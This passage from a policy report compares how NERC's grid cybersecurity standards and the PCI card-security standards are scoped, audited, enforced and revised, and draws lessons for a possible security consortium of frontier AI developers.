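The cold-weather standards that FERC reviewed in 2023 give the complaint some support. The text NERC's process produced let plant owners declare themselves exempt from freeze protection for technical, commercial or operational reasons, gave them five years to protect existing plants, and set no deadline for finishing the repairs in their corrective plans. FERC approved the standards but told NERC to fix all three points, which required another round of drafting.

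The usual defense of industry-written rules is that companies know how the equipment works and will follow rules more willingly if they have agreed to them. The 2024 dispute over wind and solar plants supports the point about expertise. Voters were protecting their own money, but they had also identified equipment that couldn't meet the draft at a reasonable cost, and the standard was probably better for the delay. The point about willingness is harder to test, but companies that agreed to NERC's voluntary rules before 2003 still broke them, so agreement is not enough without penalties.

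The ballot seems like a tolerable risk when FERC has ordered a standard. Voters can delay or weaken the standard, but NERC's board can bypass them, and FERC can demand changes afterward. The industry has more power over problems that FERC hasn't ordered NERC to address, because it can keep a standard from reaching a ballot.

After a severe freeze in the Southwest in 2011, NERC started work on a mandatory standard for cold weather. It dropped the project in 2013, when one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority and judged voluntary guidelines adequate. First and Faugust call this "one of the most regrettable missteps" in NERC's time as the official standards body. According to a report that FERC later cited, a third of the plant owners and operators surveyed still had no provisions for winter weather as of 2019. In February 2021, a freeze in Texas led to the largest deliberate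 power cuts in US history, and hundreds of people died. Throughout those years, FERC could have ordered a standard, but it left the matter to NERC.

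## How grid companies decided what the cyber rules covered

The first CIP standards were legally binding, but each power company decided which of its equipment they covered. A company could follow the procedure, conclude that it owned nothing critical, and avoid nearly all the requirements.

### Critical by whose judgment

CIP-002, the first of the eight standards, required each company to make two lists. The first covered its "critical assets," meaning the plants, substations, control centers and other facilities whose loss would affect the reliability of the grid. The second covered its "critical cyber assets," the computers essential to running those facilities. The other seven standards applied only to companies with something on the second list. In its 2007 proposal to approve the standards, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, FERC called CIP-002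 a filter that determined who had to comply with the rest.

CIP-002 also required each company to use a "risk-based assessment" to decide what the rules covered, but let it choose the method. All eight standards told companies to use "reasonable business judgment." NERC's guidance explained that courts normally do not overturn such a judgment, even a mistaken one, if the company made it in good faith, without bias, on reasonably complete information, and in the rational belief that it served the company's business interest. That last condition suits decisions about a substation much less well than a decision to buy a rival, because shareholders bear the loss from a bad purchase, while a substation failure can also cut off neighboring companies' customers. FERC's staff were skeptical about giving companies so much discretion.

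A company that declares its one medium-sized power plant critical has to vet its staff, secure its networks, keep records for auditors and risk a penalty for every lapse. Deciding that the plant isn't critical is far cheaper, because the company then only has to document its reasoning. Both choices are lawful as long as the method is defensible.

Engineers also had a good-faith argument for declaring nothing critical. The industry designs the grid to survive the sudden loss of any one large component, so no single plant looks critical.

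### The 2009 survey

NERC asked companies what they had declared for the second half of 2008. Michael Assante, its chief security officer, reported the results to the industry in an April 7, 2009 letter titled *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*.

| Group | Share declaring at least one critical asset |
|---|---|
| All separate companies that responded | 31% |
| Generation owners and operators | 29% |
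| Transmission owners | Under 63% |

Only 23 percent of the companies had declared a critical cyber asset, so the other 77 percent could ignore seven of the eight standards.

Assante had expected fairly low numbers, since most small companies own nothing very important to the grid. But he doubted the figures for generation and transmission. He also promised to look into whether 73 percent of one group of companies owned nothing whose loss would affect the grid.

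Assante's letter also answered the engineers' argument. Planning for the loss of one component works for failures caused by storms or wear, which are mostly independent. But an intruder can take over every device in a substation, or in several substations, and misuse the equipment as well as switch it off. Assante thought companies had started by assuming nothing was critical and added items to the list. He suggested they instead assume everything was critical and remove an item only once they had shown it wasn't.

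The survey is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. In a letter the same year, FERC (2009) pointed out that NERC had counted small and large companies equally, so nobody knew how much of the country's generating capacity the 29 percent represented. If those companies owned most of the big plants, coverage was better than it looked. But a company with twenty important plants counted as a "yes" even if it had declared only one. FERC still considered the gap serious. The survey doesn't show which companies deliberately undercounted and which reasoned as their engineers always had, but the rules required less work from both.

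### Fixed thresholds

In version 5 of the standards, NERC replaced the companies' own methods with one set of criteria for everyone. It also dropped the all-or-nothing design, so every relevant system on the high-voltage grid gets at least basic protection. A device is relevant if its failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. According to NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022), this expanded the rules' coverage from a fairly small number of critical cyber assets to "literally millions" of devices.

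| Category | Main examples |
|---|---|
| High impact | Systems at control centers that run large parts of the grid, such as those balancing supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts of generation |
| Medium impact | Systems that could shut down 1,500 megawatts or more at one plant; systems for major substations; smaller control centers |
| Low impact | All other relevant systems |

The 1,500-megawatt threshold reflects the average reserve that grid operators must keep available to cover a sudden loss. A larger loss could exceed an operator's reserve.

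The categories apply to computer systems rather than whole plants, and this distinction matters a great deal for plants near the threshold. Suppose one plant has two 800-megawatt units and another has two 700-megawatt units.

| Plant | Control systems | Most power one system could cut off | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 megawatts | One, shared by both units | 1,600 megawatts | Medium |
| 1,600 megawatts | A separate one for each unit | 800 megawatts | Low |
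| 1,400 megawatts | One, shared by both units | 1,400 megawatts | Low |

The owner of the larger plant can therefore leave the medium category by splitting its control system. NERC reports that many companies did this and regards it as a success, because an intruder who gets into one system can no longer shut down both units. This is an improvement, but the rules also require fewer protections for the two new systems than for the old one, and an intruder who can break into one may be able to break into the other. The owner of the smaller plant has no such reason to split its system, although one break-in there could cut off 1,400 megawatts.

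Any fixed threshold produces odd results like these, but an auditor can at least check a plant's output against a number. In 2008 an auditor would have had to dispute each company's own judgment of what was critical. The card brands never had this problem, since they set a merchant's level by counting transactions that pass through their own networks. A company that decides for itself what a standard covers has a financial reason to find little to cover. A law for frontier AI would have to settle the same question of coverage when it defined which companies count as frontier developers.

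### Staying under 1,500 megawatts

Companies still apply the thresholds themselves, and FERC's auditors have found mistakes in three successive years. A control center that operates several plants also counts as at least medium impact if the plants add up to 1,500 megawatts on one interconnected grid. In *2024 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2024), FERC's staff described companies that had divided one control center into several on paper, each below the threshold. These centers shared a building and infrastructure and were separated only by electronic access controls. The rules let an owner separate the units of a plant, but not divide a control center in this way. The staff wrote that the companies had wanted to reduce their compliance risk and hadn't fully understood the limits.

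A year later, FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) described control centers whose owners had left small generators out of the total. Many of these generators were under 10 megavolt-amperes (a unit close to the megawatt), too small to matter individually, but the auditors had seen companies operate more than 500 of them, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes. Anyone who took over such a control center could switch off as much power as a very large plant produces.

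*FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that some affiliates and outside vendors controlled several companies' generation from one place. Together the plants met the medium-impact criteria, but each company had assessed only its own share and rated itself low-impact. Auditors also found new plants selling power before their owners had registered with NERC or categorized their systems. One had operated above the size threshold for more than a year before registering. Some owners had planned to wait until every phase of construction was complete.

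FERC's audit reports are anonymous and don't include the number of companies that made each mistake, so they can't show how common the problem is. The auditors found that most of the security procedures they examined met the standards, but the mistakes they describe all left companies with fewer requirements than they should have had. In March 2026 FERC approved a revised definition of "control center," which it expects to help companies identify their risks (FERC, 2026).

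NERC nearly moved more systems into the low-impact category. In May 2020 its board adopted a new test for control centers that belong to transmission owners, based on the number and voltage of the lines each center controls. Centers below the threshold would have been low impact. That December, investigators revealed that intruders had compromised SolarWinds Orion, a network management program that many companies used. Two months later the board withdrew the test, citing the need for caution about any criteria that might let more companies rate their systems low impact.

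### Outside the rules, or barely inside

The largest gap is local distribution, which Congress excluded from Section 215. NERC's definition of the grid generally starts at 100 kilovolts, so a system that only switches neighborhood lines generally falls outside the CIP standards, even if an attacker could use it to black out thousands of homes. The standards also don't cover customers' equipment, although federal auditors have identified high-wattage, internet-connected household devices as a growing weakness of the grid.

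The rules cover low-impact systems, but the requirements are light. For high- and medium-impact systems, companies must handle some tasks, such as security patching, device by device. For low-impact systems, a company writes a security plan for the whole site that covers staff awareness, physical and electronic access, incident response, and the laptops and USB drives that workers bring in.

NERC's 2022 review found large gaps in these requirements. Companies didn't have to verify remote users' identities before letting them into a low-impact network, or encrypt commands sent over the public internet from a control center to a substation. The reviewers couldn't estimate the total danger from such connections because nobody knew how many sites relied on the internet with only a firewall for protection.

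A thief or vandal at one of these sites would usually cause only a local problem. The greater danger is an attack on many sites at once. Most of the generating sites with low-impact systems produce less than 500 megawatts, but four sites of 400 megawatts add up to 1,600, which is above the threshold for a single plant. In the earlier example, an attacker who got into both systems at the divided plant and the one at its smaller neighbor could cut off 3,000 megawatts without breaching any system rated above low impact.

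In December 2006, before the CIP standards were binding, FERC's staff warned that attackers could hit many small companies at once, or use a small company to get into a larger one. They recommended that the standards apply regardless of size. NERC and many companies replied that coverage should depend on who owned critical assets. FERC accepted NERC's approach, partly because it expected companies with critical systems to distrust all outside connections. Such distrust may stop an intruder from moving from a small company into a large one, but it doesn't protect the small companies.

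### The GAO's recommendations

In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the analysis behind FERC's threshold had not considered a coordinated attack on scattered targets. FERC therefore could not be sure that the threshold was adequate.

GAO didn't claim to know how bad such an attack would be. Cyberattacks had disrupted power abroad but reportedly not in the United States, and federal estimates of possible outages had serious limitations. The Department of Energy's assessment, for example, used a model of only part of the grid as it existed around 1980.

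GAO recommended that FERC study the risk of a coordinated attack and decide whether to change the threshold. It also asked FERC to consider bringing the standards closer to the federal government's general cybersecurity framework, and asked the Department of Energy for a full plan for grid cybersecurity. Both agencies agreed.

FERC asked for public comments in June 2020, and NERC later assembled the team that wrote the 2022 review. The team recommended leaving the thresholds unchanged, reasoning that each low-impact system really is low impact on its own. It also recommended strengthening the basic protections that apply to all low-impact systems. Ten of the team's fifteen members came from associations of power companies and grid operators, whose members would have had to pay if the thresholds were lowered. The recommendation is still sensible, because if NERC had halved the threshold to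 750 megawatts, an attacker could have combined more sites below it. Better protection for every low-impact site makes each one harder to use in an attack.

NERC turned the main recommendations into a revised standard, CIP-003-11, and filed it in December 2024. FERC then closed the inquiry it had opened in 2020, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). FERC approved the standard in March 2026 through *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). Where a low-impact site has outside network connections, the company must now plan to verify remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. FERC counted 1,673 US companies and other organizations that would have to comply, and estimated that it would cost a small one about $34,000.

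Two members of the public objected that detecting an intruder is little use if nobody has to respond by a deadline. FERC declined to add a deadline, noting that low-impact sites already need an incident response plan. FERC had also raised the idea of a new study of threats to these sites, because new threats had appeared since 2022. NERC and the industry's trade associations argued that a study would duplicate work already under way, and FERC decided not to order one.

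GAO considers both of its recommendations to FERC fulfilled. On the second, FERC ordered a standard for monitoring activity inside companies' networks, and NERC submitted one in June 2024. The news site Industrial Cyber reported in 2023 that the order covered all high-impact and some medium-impact systems, and only required NERC to study whether monitoring would be feasible for the rest. As of March 2026, the Department of Energy had still not produced its plan and had no estimated date for it.

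## Audits, penalties and secrecy in grid security

After a power company sorts its systems into high, medium and low impact, it must protect them as the CIP standards require. NERC delegates most of the work of checking this to six regional bodies, each responsible for part of North America. A power company has to accept the regional body for its area, whereas a merchant chooses and pays its own PCI assessor.

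### A missed deadline, from discovery to closure

Suppose a utility hires a contractor to review security patches for the computers in a medium-impact control center, and the contractor misses CIP-007's 35-day deadline by 70 days. The utility has broken the standard, because under the rules FERC describes, a company remains responsible for the tasks it delegates.

The regional body might discover the lapse through a scheduled audit, a random spot check, an investigation or a complaint, but more often the company finds it first. In the first half of 2025, the regional bodies received 863 reports of possible violations across all NERC standards, and companies' own controls had caught nearly 80 percent of them, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025) report.

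Companies have good reasons to report their own violations, since doing so can reduce the penalty. A company whose internal controls have passed a formal review can also keep a log of its minor violations. The regional body reviews the log periodically and presumes that it will close these violations without a fine. It announces audits 270 days ahead and sends a formal letter 90 days ahead. This gives the company plenty of time to fix problems, but it must also show evidence of what it did in the past.

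The regional body then judges how much risk the violation posed to the grid. That judgment largely determines which of four tracks the case follows.

| Track | Usual cases | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal risk | No |
| Find, fix and track | Mostly moderate risk | No |
| Spreadsheet notice of penalty | Minimal or moderate risk | Possible |
| Full notice of penalty | Serious risk, or many smaller violations that suggest a wider problem | Possible |

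If the missed patches were unimportant, the utility would probably get a compliance exception and 12 months to complete its fix. If it had missed the same deadline the year before, or if one of the patches closed a hole that attackers were already using, the regional body might seek a penalty.

The penalty would start with a base amount that depends on how much harm a breach of that requirement could do and how far the utility fell short. That amount would then rise or fall based on the utility's record, its cooperation and its efforts to fix the problem. Finally, the penalty could be reduced if the utility couldn't afford it. If the utility broke the rule to cut costs, the money it saved could be added to the penalty.

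A settlement can replace this calculation, and nearly every case ends in one. First and Faugust found that all but 44 of the 1,025 violations NERC posted publicly in spreadsheet notices from 2011 to 2020 had a settlement agreement.

NERC files the penalty with FERC. The utility then has 30 days to appeal, and FERC can also open a review on its own initiative. If neither happens, the penalty becomes final on the 31st day. From 2008 until it published its 2024 primer, FERC reviewed one penalty on its own initiative and two on appeal, and upheld all three. A utility can therefore contest a penalty before paying it, whereas a merchant may have to dispute one after its acquirer has taken the money.

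### A million dollars a day

FERC originally capped penalties at $1 million per violation per day, and the cap rises with inflation. Its primer lists the cap as $1,291,894, so the 70-day lapse could in theory cost the utility $90.4 million.

Actual penalties for routine violations have been tiny by comparison. In October 2009, NERC sent FERC 564 penalties against 140 companies in a single filing. Of those penalties, 541 were for zero dollars. The other 23 ranged from $1,000 to $15,000 and totaled $91,000. FERC has re-examined all the evidence from scratch for only one penalty, of $52,000, which it upheld in 2015.

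NERC chose old and relatively minor violations for the 2009 filing, so those amounts are weak evidence of how it treats the worst cases. Section 215 also requires a penalty to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and to take account of efforts to fix it, so the penalty for a late patch review that did no harm should be far below the maximum.

Most violations now end without a fine. Fewer than 10 percent of the violations that regional bodies processed in the first half of 2025 posed a moderate or serious risk, and some of these went through the find, fix and track process, which carries no penalty. The rest posed minimal risk, and most were probably treated as compliance exceptions, which also carry no penalty.

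The high cap still matters for companies that neglect security on purpose. Suppose a utility saves $5 million by skipping a required security project and has an even chance of getting caught. If the regional body only took back the $5 million, the utility would still gain $2.5 million on average. Removing the expected profit would take another $5 million in penalties, which the cap allows for a violation lasting four days. The utility also can't count on its customers to cover the fine.

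### Why NERC stopped treating every violation alike

In the first years of mandatory standards, the regional bodies prepared a full record for every violation. Even a trivial violation with no penalty required a settlement agreement, a formal plan for fixing the problem, and proof that the company had carried out the plan. Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and the regional bodies fell badly behind.

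FERC agreed in 2009 that the paperwork should match the importance of the violation. NERC introduced the find, fix and track process in 2011 and proposed compliance exceptions in 2014. Open violations were still 11.9 months old on average in 2012 and 11.2 months old in 2013. The regional bodies have made more progress recently, and RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reported that the backlog shrank by nearly half in 2025.

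Most of the standards that regularly appear on NERC's list of violations are security rules. Five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 reports in 2025, while the most frequently broken operations and planning standard accounted for 89. The CIP standards reported most often in the first half of the year were CIP-007, CIP-010, which covers changes to system configuration, and CIP-004, which covers staff access.

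These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the three standards govern tasks that companies repeat constantly. A utility that has to review patches for 500 devices every 35 days carries out about 5,200 reviews a year, and if it gets 99.9 percent of them right, it will still break the rule about five times. NERC treats a high volume of self-reported violations as a sign that companies are good at catching their own mistakes. That's reasonable, but it means that either a rise or a fall in the count could be good or bad news.

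The lighter treatment depends on regional bodies rating the risk correctly. NERC and FERC staff check a sample of the no-fine cases every year, and *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (RTO Insider, 2025) reported that the latest review found no problems. These reviews cover only reported cases, which is a good reason to keep auditing for violations that nobody reported.

FERC has been stricter about audits than about fines. In 2022 it refused to let NERC drop the minimum audit frequency for the organizations that run the most critical parts of the grid. It also rejected a plan to replace monthly reporting of compliance exceptions with periodic samples. The year before, it found that NERC hadn't completed its own audits of the regional bodies.

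### What outsiders can see

FERC's regulations require a notice of penalty to identify the violator, the requirement it broke, the facts and the penalty. NERC has repeatedly asked to publish less about minor cases. In 2014 it proposed keeping compliance exceptions private, arguing that posting trivial violations wasted resources. FERC refused because it thought publication would educate other companies and help outsiders check NERC's work. In 2017 NERC asked to stop posting the minor violations that companies log themselves, and FERC refused again.

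Those disputes concerned NERC's standards in general. Security violations are harder to make public, because an intruder can learn where to go and what to try from a notice that a named utility was 70 days late in patching its control center. FERC's original rules made an exception to disclosure where publishing a violation could endanger the system. FERC also keeps its own CIP audits confidential, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* notes, and publishes only general lessons from them.

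Customers pay for a utility's security through their bills, but they can't object to its poor work if its name is kept secret. Researchers can't check whether regional bodies go easy on large companies or repeat offenders. Secrecy meant to protect utilities from attack also spares NERC and FERC embarrassment if they handle a case badly.

The security argument for secrecy is strongest before the utility fixes the problem. Over the past five years, about 80 percent of completed fixes came within six months of the report, so the most dangerous period is usually fairly short. Old violations can still help an attacker, since a company that was careless about patches three times may be careless again. But that risk is a much better reason to withhold technical details and delay publication than to hide a company's name forever. FERC could publish the name and the size of the fine a year or two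 after the fix, and keep the description of the weakness secret for longer. An attacker might still use the published names to choose targets, but by then the companies would have had time to improve.

### Has the grid become safer?

A common complaint about detailed security rules is that they encourage companies to focus on passing audits instead of stopping intruders. NERC's own planning committee made a version of this complaint in a 2011 draft paper, whose 18 recommendations aimed to let companies concentrate more on reliability and less on administration.

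A company can also follow the text of a standard and still miss a new danger. According to Ampyx Cyber, FERC raised the subject of AI tools' access under CIP-004 in its 2026 audit lessons. CIP-004 requires background checks on employees, which doesn't obviously fit software.

Defenders of the rules can reply that the grid had no common binding minimum for cybersecurity before 2008. CIP forced utilities that had done nothing to start vetting staff and installing patches, even if those that already took security seriously may have gained little except paperwork. FERC also argued in 2010 that auditors need documents to confirm compliance, and that keeping them may help a company concentrate on what the standard requires. The defenders have the better argument because grid security is a weak-link problem, in which the worst-protected companies matter most. The no-fine tracks also answer part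 of the complaint by cutting the paperwork for small mistakes.

The minimum may still be too low. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the grid standards didn't fully cover a leading standards organization's best practices. They suggest that industry-written rules may be less stringent than government ones, but they also found that government rules can go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

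Records of attacks don't settle the question. NERC received only one report of a qualifying cyber incident under its incident-reporting standard for 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026), and its information-sharing center received fewer reports than in any earlier year on record. This could mean that companies keep intruders out, that they fail to notice them, or that most of what they notice doesn't meet the standard's definition.

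The absence of a major blackout from a cyberattack is also weak evidence that the CIP standards work. Suppose that such a blackout would happen once every 50 years on average without the standards, and that the standards halve the risk. The chance of no such blackout in the 18 years since 2008 would be about 70 percent without the standards and 83 percent with them, so an uneventful 18 years was likely either way.

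FERC has been asking NERC for better measures for more than a decade. In 2014 it said it could not easily tell how much the find, fix and track process had directly benefited reliability. In 2015 it told NERC to develop measures that would show real improvements, such as faster detection and correction of minor violations. In 2024 it ordered a full set of measures for judging NERC's performance, and NERC filed its proposals in 2025. Faster detection would show that companies were getting better at following the standards, but not necessarily that they were harder to attack.

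This lack of data extends beyond the grid, and it is why Mitch and colleagues couldn't rank the systems they compared by how well they protect companies. A regulator could get better evidence by sending professional testers to attempt break-ins at a random sample of sites each year, under conditions that wouldn't endanger the power supply. It could publish the share of attempts that succeeded without naming any utility. A fall in that share would be much better evidence of progress than a fall in the number of violations, and an attacker would learn very little from it about any particular utility.

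## How long each body takes to change a rule

Both systems usually take years to turn a known weakness into a rule that companies have to follow. For six changes, the table shows how many months it took to write the rule, how many FERC took to approve it, and how many companies then had to prepare. For the grid standards, the count starts with FERC's order. For the card rules, it starts when researchers disclosed the flaw or when the council first asked for comments.

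| Change | Clock starts | Writing | FERC approval | Time to comply | In force | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards: end of an insecure encryption protocol | October 2014 | 6 | None needed | 38 | June 2018 | 44 |
| Cards: PCI DSS version 4.0 | Late 2017 | 52 | None needed | 36 | March 2025 | 88 |
| Grid: version 5 of the CIP standards | January 2008 | 60 | 10 | 31 | July 2016 | 101 |
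| Grid: supply-chain security | July 2016 | 14 | 13 | 23 | October 2020 | 50 |
| Grid: monitoring inside control networks | January 2023 | 17 | 12 | 39 | October 2028 | 68 |
| Grid: physical security of substations | March 2014 | 3 | 6 | 10 | October 2015 | 19 |

The end dates for the grid are when the main requirements take effect, but some sites get longer to comply. Counting from FERC's order also understates the delay. Gunmen attacked the Metcalf substation in California in April 2013, eleven months before FERC ordered a standard on physical security. The SolarWinds intrusion came to light two years before FERC ordered companies to monitor activity inside their networks. Counted from those events, the totals are about 30 months for the physical security standard and 94 months for the monitoring standard.

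### Seven years for a new card standard

The PCI Security Standards Council doesn't need a government's approval, but version 4.0 still took longer than three of the four grid changes. The council issued version 3.2 in April 2016 and updated it to 3.2.1 in 2018 to account for deadlines that had already passed. Merchants therefore spent nearly six years under much the same rules before version 4.0.

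The PCI Security Standards Council first requested comments on a new version in late 2017 and later planned two more rounds on drafts of the new text, Digital Transactions reported. Under the old process, companies had commented only on the existing standard. By the time version 4.0 came out on March 31, 2022, more than 200 organizations had sent in over 6,000 comments, according to the council's *Securing the Future of Payments* (2022).

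Companies could keep using version 3.2.1 for another two years. Sutcliffe (2023), in *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3*, counted 64 new requirements, 13 of which applied from a company's first assessment under version 4.0. The other 51 became mandatory on March 31, 2025, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*. More than six years earlier, attackers had stolen card data through altered code on an airline's website, the kind of theft that the new rules on payment-page scripts address.

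The PCI Security Standards Council opened the current version of PCI DSS, 4.0.1, for comment from June 3 to July 20, 2026 (*Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions*, 2026). If the comments lead to another major version and the council works at the same pace as before, the last new requirements will become mandatory in about October 2033.

### The deadline that moved

The council can act faster when it is responding to a single flaw. Online shops once used a protocol called SSL, and early versions of its successor, TLS, to encrypt data sent between the shop and a customer's browser. In October 2014 researchers disclosed POODLE, a flaw that could let an attacker on the connection read some of that data. No patch could adequately repair the old protocols. Six months later, version 3.1 of PCI DSS required companies to stop relying on them by June 30, 2016.

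In December 2015 the council postponed the deadline for migrating from SSL and early TLS by two years. Its general manager, Stephen Orfei, told Professional Security that the switch was technically simple but had raised business problems, and that the council didn't want to protect merchants "at the expense of turning away business." A shop that switches off an old protocol can lose customers whose phones or browsers don't support the new one. Retail and restaurant trade groups were among those that had sent the council feedback (Gray, 2015, *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS*).

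The council required some steps before the 2018 deadline. New systems had to use a secure version immediately, payment processors had to offer one by June 2016, and everyone else needed a written plan for switching. Some of the flaws scored 4.3 on the ten-point severity scale, enough to fail a merchant's quarterly scan. The council relaxed this check as well as the deadline by letting merchants get an exception if they showed the scanning company their plan.

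Another council official told eWeek that the delay seemed safe because criminals weren't yet using these flaws to reach card data. Waiting was reasonable for cards, since banks can replace stolen numbers and would probably have noticed a wave of fraud. It would be much riskier for model weights, because the first sign that attackers were using a flaw could be a theft that nobody can undo.

### Where the grid's time goes

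NERC spent five years writing version 5 of the CIP standards, which replaced companies' own judgments about what was critical with fixed thresholds. It made smaller changes in interim versions. NERC (2022) still listed version 5 among its successes at meeting urgent risks "on tight timelines." NERC measures a project from the day its Standards Committee first sees the proposal to the last day of voting. This excludes FERC's review and the time companies get to comply.

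Much of the delay that NERC measures comes before drafting starts. Agreeing on the scope took about four months on average for projects begun in 2016 and about nine for those begun in 2019. In one cold-weather project, the scope took a year and the standard only eight months.

Failed ballots add more time. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) describes a "Lather, Rinse, Repeat" cycle in which a team posts a draft, answers written comments, revises the text and posts it again. Commenters often object to particular words because of how an auditor might read them. The drafters are volunteers with other jobs, and replacing one who leaves can take two or three months.

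Voting on a NERC standard is fairly quick. NERC's recent revision of the physical security standard took almost 25 months from the first comment period to the end of the final ballot, according to the dates in NERC's board papers. Comments and votes were open for about six of those months. The drafting team spent most of the rest rewriting text that voters had rejected.

A FERC deadline speeds up this part of the process. In June 2025 FERC approved the standard on monitoring inside control networks and told NERC to extend it to systems that control access to those networks, such as door-entry systems. NERC spent a month waiting for FERC to clarify the order, but still finished voting on March 5, 2026, about eight months after the order was issued. It then took more than three months for the text to reach a board meeting. NERC had no FERC order when it set out to make companies report sudden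 losses of solar and wind power. Its own report recommended better reporting in November 2020, and the project ended in March 2026, more than five years later.

After the vote, FERC took about a year to approve each of the supply-chain and monitoring standards. Companies then got even longer to comply. They have 39 months for the monitoring standard, partly because they must buy equipment and install it in control networks that have to keep running. Approval and compliance add up to more than four years for that standard, not counting the time NERC spent writing it.

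### A physical security standard in 77 days

The attackers at Metcalf cut telephone cables and fired rifles at the substation, disabling 17 transformers. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Press coverage in early 2014 brought the attack wide public attention, and several senators called for action. On March 7, 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard on physical security. NERC filed one 77 days later, on May 23.

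The deadline explains much of the speed, but FERC had also made the standard easier to write and approve. Its order covered only the most critical facilities, so most companies had little to lose by voting yes. It also set out the basic steps: identify the critical sites, assess the threats to them, and write a security plan. Owners could choose their own fences, cameras or walls, which left less to argue about. NERC also shortened the comment periods, which its rules already allowed in special cases.

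The 2014 standard had postponed some of the difficult work by leaving questions to the owners, such as what their studies must include and how to treat nearby or jointly owned substations. In December 2022, after reports of attacks on substations had increased, FERC asked NERC whether the standard was still adequate. NERC's revision dealt with those questions. FERC hadn't ordered a revision or set a deadline for one, and the final ballot closed 42 months after its request. NERC had filed the original standard less than three months after FERC ordered it.

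### Emergency orders and alerts

In December 2015 Congress created a way to bypass the standards process in emergencies. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can order power companies to take protective measures, without notice or a hearing if necessary. An order lasts up to 15 days and can be renewed. During an attack, the Secretary could order companies to disconnect a compromised system, but these temporary orders don't replace a rule about how to build the system.

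NERC can also give advice within weeks by issuing an alert. On April 16, 2026, its board approved one about data centers that disconnect from the grid without warning, and NERC published it 18 days later. NERC urged grid companies to take seven actions but required them only to report back by August 3. It opened its project for a binding standard on the same subject in March 2026 and, as Patel reported, did not file the proposal with FERC until November, even though the project was unusually fast.

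### Reforming the process

NERC's last attempt to speed up its standards process had little effect. Rule changes in 2023 allowed shorter comment periods and let a team skip the final ballot if the previous one reached 85 percent approval. NERC's staff found only modest time savings. The reformers had also wanted proposals already vetted by technical experts to go through a shorter comment process, but after the rules were reworded, more of these proposals went through the longer one.

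The overhaul now under way goes further. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a plan in which NERC would have staff write first drafts, limit the number of ballots, rank proposed projects twice a year and give urgent ones a faster route. A new oversight body could pause or stop a project at any stage. These changes address the slow scoping and repeated redrafting, but they don't shorten FERC's review or the time companies get to comply. The reform itself will have taken more than two years by the time NERC's board, which set up the task force in February 2025, votes on the new rules.

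### Compared with AI releases

Leading AI developers released new models every few months in 2026. A developer that releases a major model every six months would release three in the 19 months that the physical security standard took, and eleven in the 68 months that the network monitoring standard took.

Model releases are an imperfect measure of how quickly security rules go out of date, because a new model doesn't necessarily make the protections around its weights obsolete. A sealed network that can protect this year's weights can probably protect next year's. Security rules go out of date when attackers gain new abilities, but AI is changing those quickly too. Sperisen and colleagues found a jump in novices' hacking ability between 2025 and April 2026. If a standard begun in January 2025 took as long as the supply-chain rules, it wouldn't come into force until March 2029.

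A body of frontier developers could probably write rules faster than NERC, because it would have far fewer companies to satisfy. It would have more trouble shortening the time companies need to comply, since approving a rule faster wouldn't speed up the construction of a secure data center.

### Goals instead of lists

One reply is that a standard should set goals, such as resisting a state attacker, because goals go out of date more slowly than lists of controls. The card council moved in this direction with version 4.0, which replaced "firewalls" with the broader term "network security controls" and gives companies more freedom in how they meet a requirement's objective. Detailed rules can also hold back better technology. NERC's staff wrote in 2022 that the reliability standards needed revision before power companies could benefit fully from cloud computing.

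NERC wrote the physical security standard in under three months, partly because it let owners decide so much for themselves, and then spent years trying to make their decisions consistent. The first CIP standards left even more to companies' judgment, and most companies decided that they owned nothing critical. Flexible rules also need explaining. The card council published new guidance on its flexible option in June 2026, more than four years after version 4.0 came out, according to a list of council posts alongside *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026).

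A requirement to "resist a state attacker" would be even harder to check. An assessor can confirm that a network has no outside connection, but not that a foreign intelligence service would fail to get in. The assessor would need a list of measures currently considered good enough, and that list would go out of date as attackers improved. RAND's security levels already pair each goal with such a list.

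The argument for goals therefore holds for the main text of a standard, but frequent updates are still needed. A consortium could make the goal binding and let its technical staff revise the list of accepted measures every few months without a vote. That would avoid NERC's cycle of failed ballots, but members would have to follow a list they hadn't approved, which is much the same complaint merchants make about PCI DSS.

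## What frontier developers have agreed to so far

Frontier developers have no common security standard, so a consortium would have to write one before making it binding. As of early December 2026, they have an association that publishes advice, a safety accord that six companies signed at the White House, deadlines for carrying out that accord, and a plan for a standards body, none of which carries a known penalty.

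The commitments also deal mostly with how AI models behave. Testing can show whether a model would help someone build a weapon, or would break into computers without being told to. Security keeps thieves and dishonest employees away from the model's weights. A developer could test its models thoroughly and still leave the weights where one employee could copy them.

| Arrangement | Companies | On protecting weights | If a company breaks it |
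|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Advice and shared information | No known penalty |
| White House accord and its deadlines | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | No specific commitment reported | No penalty |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Nothing reported so far | Not yet settled |

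### The Frontier Model Forum

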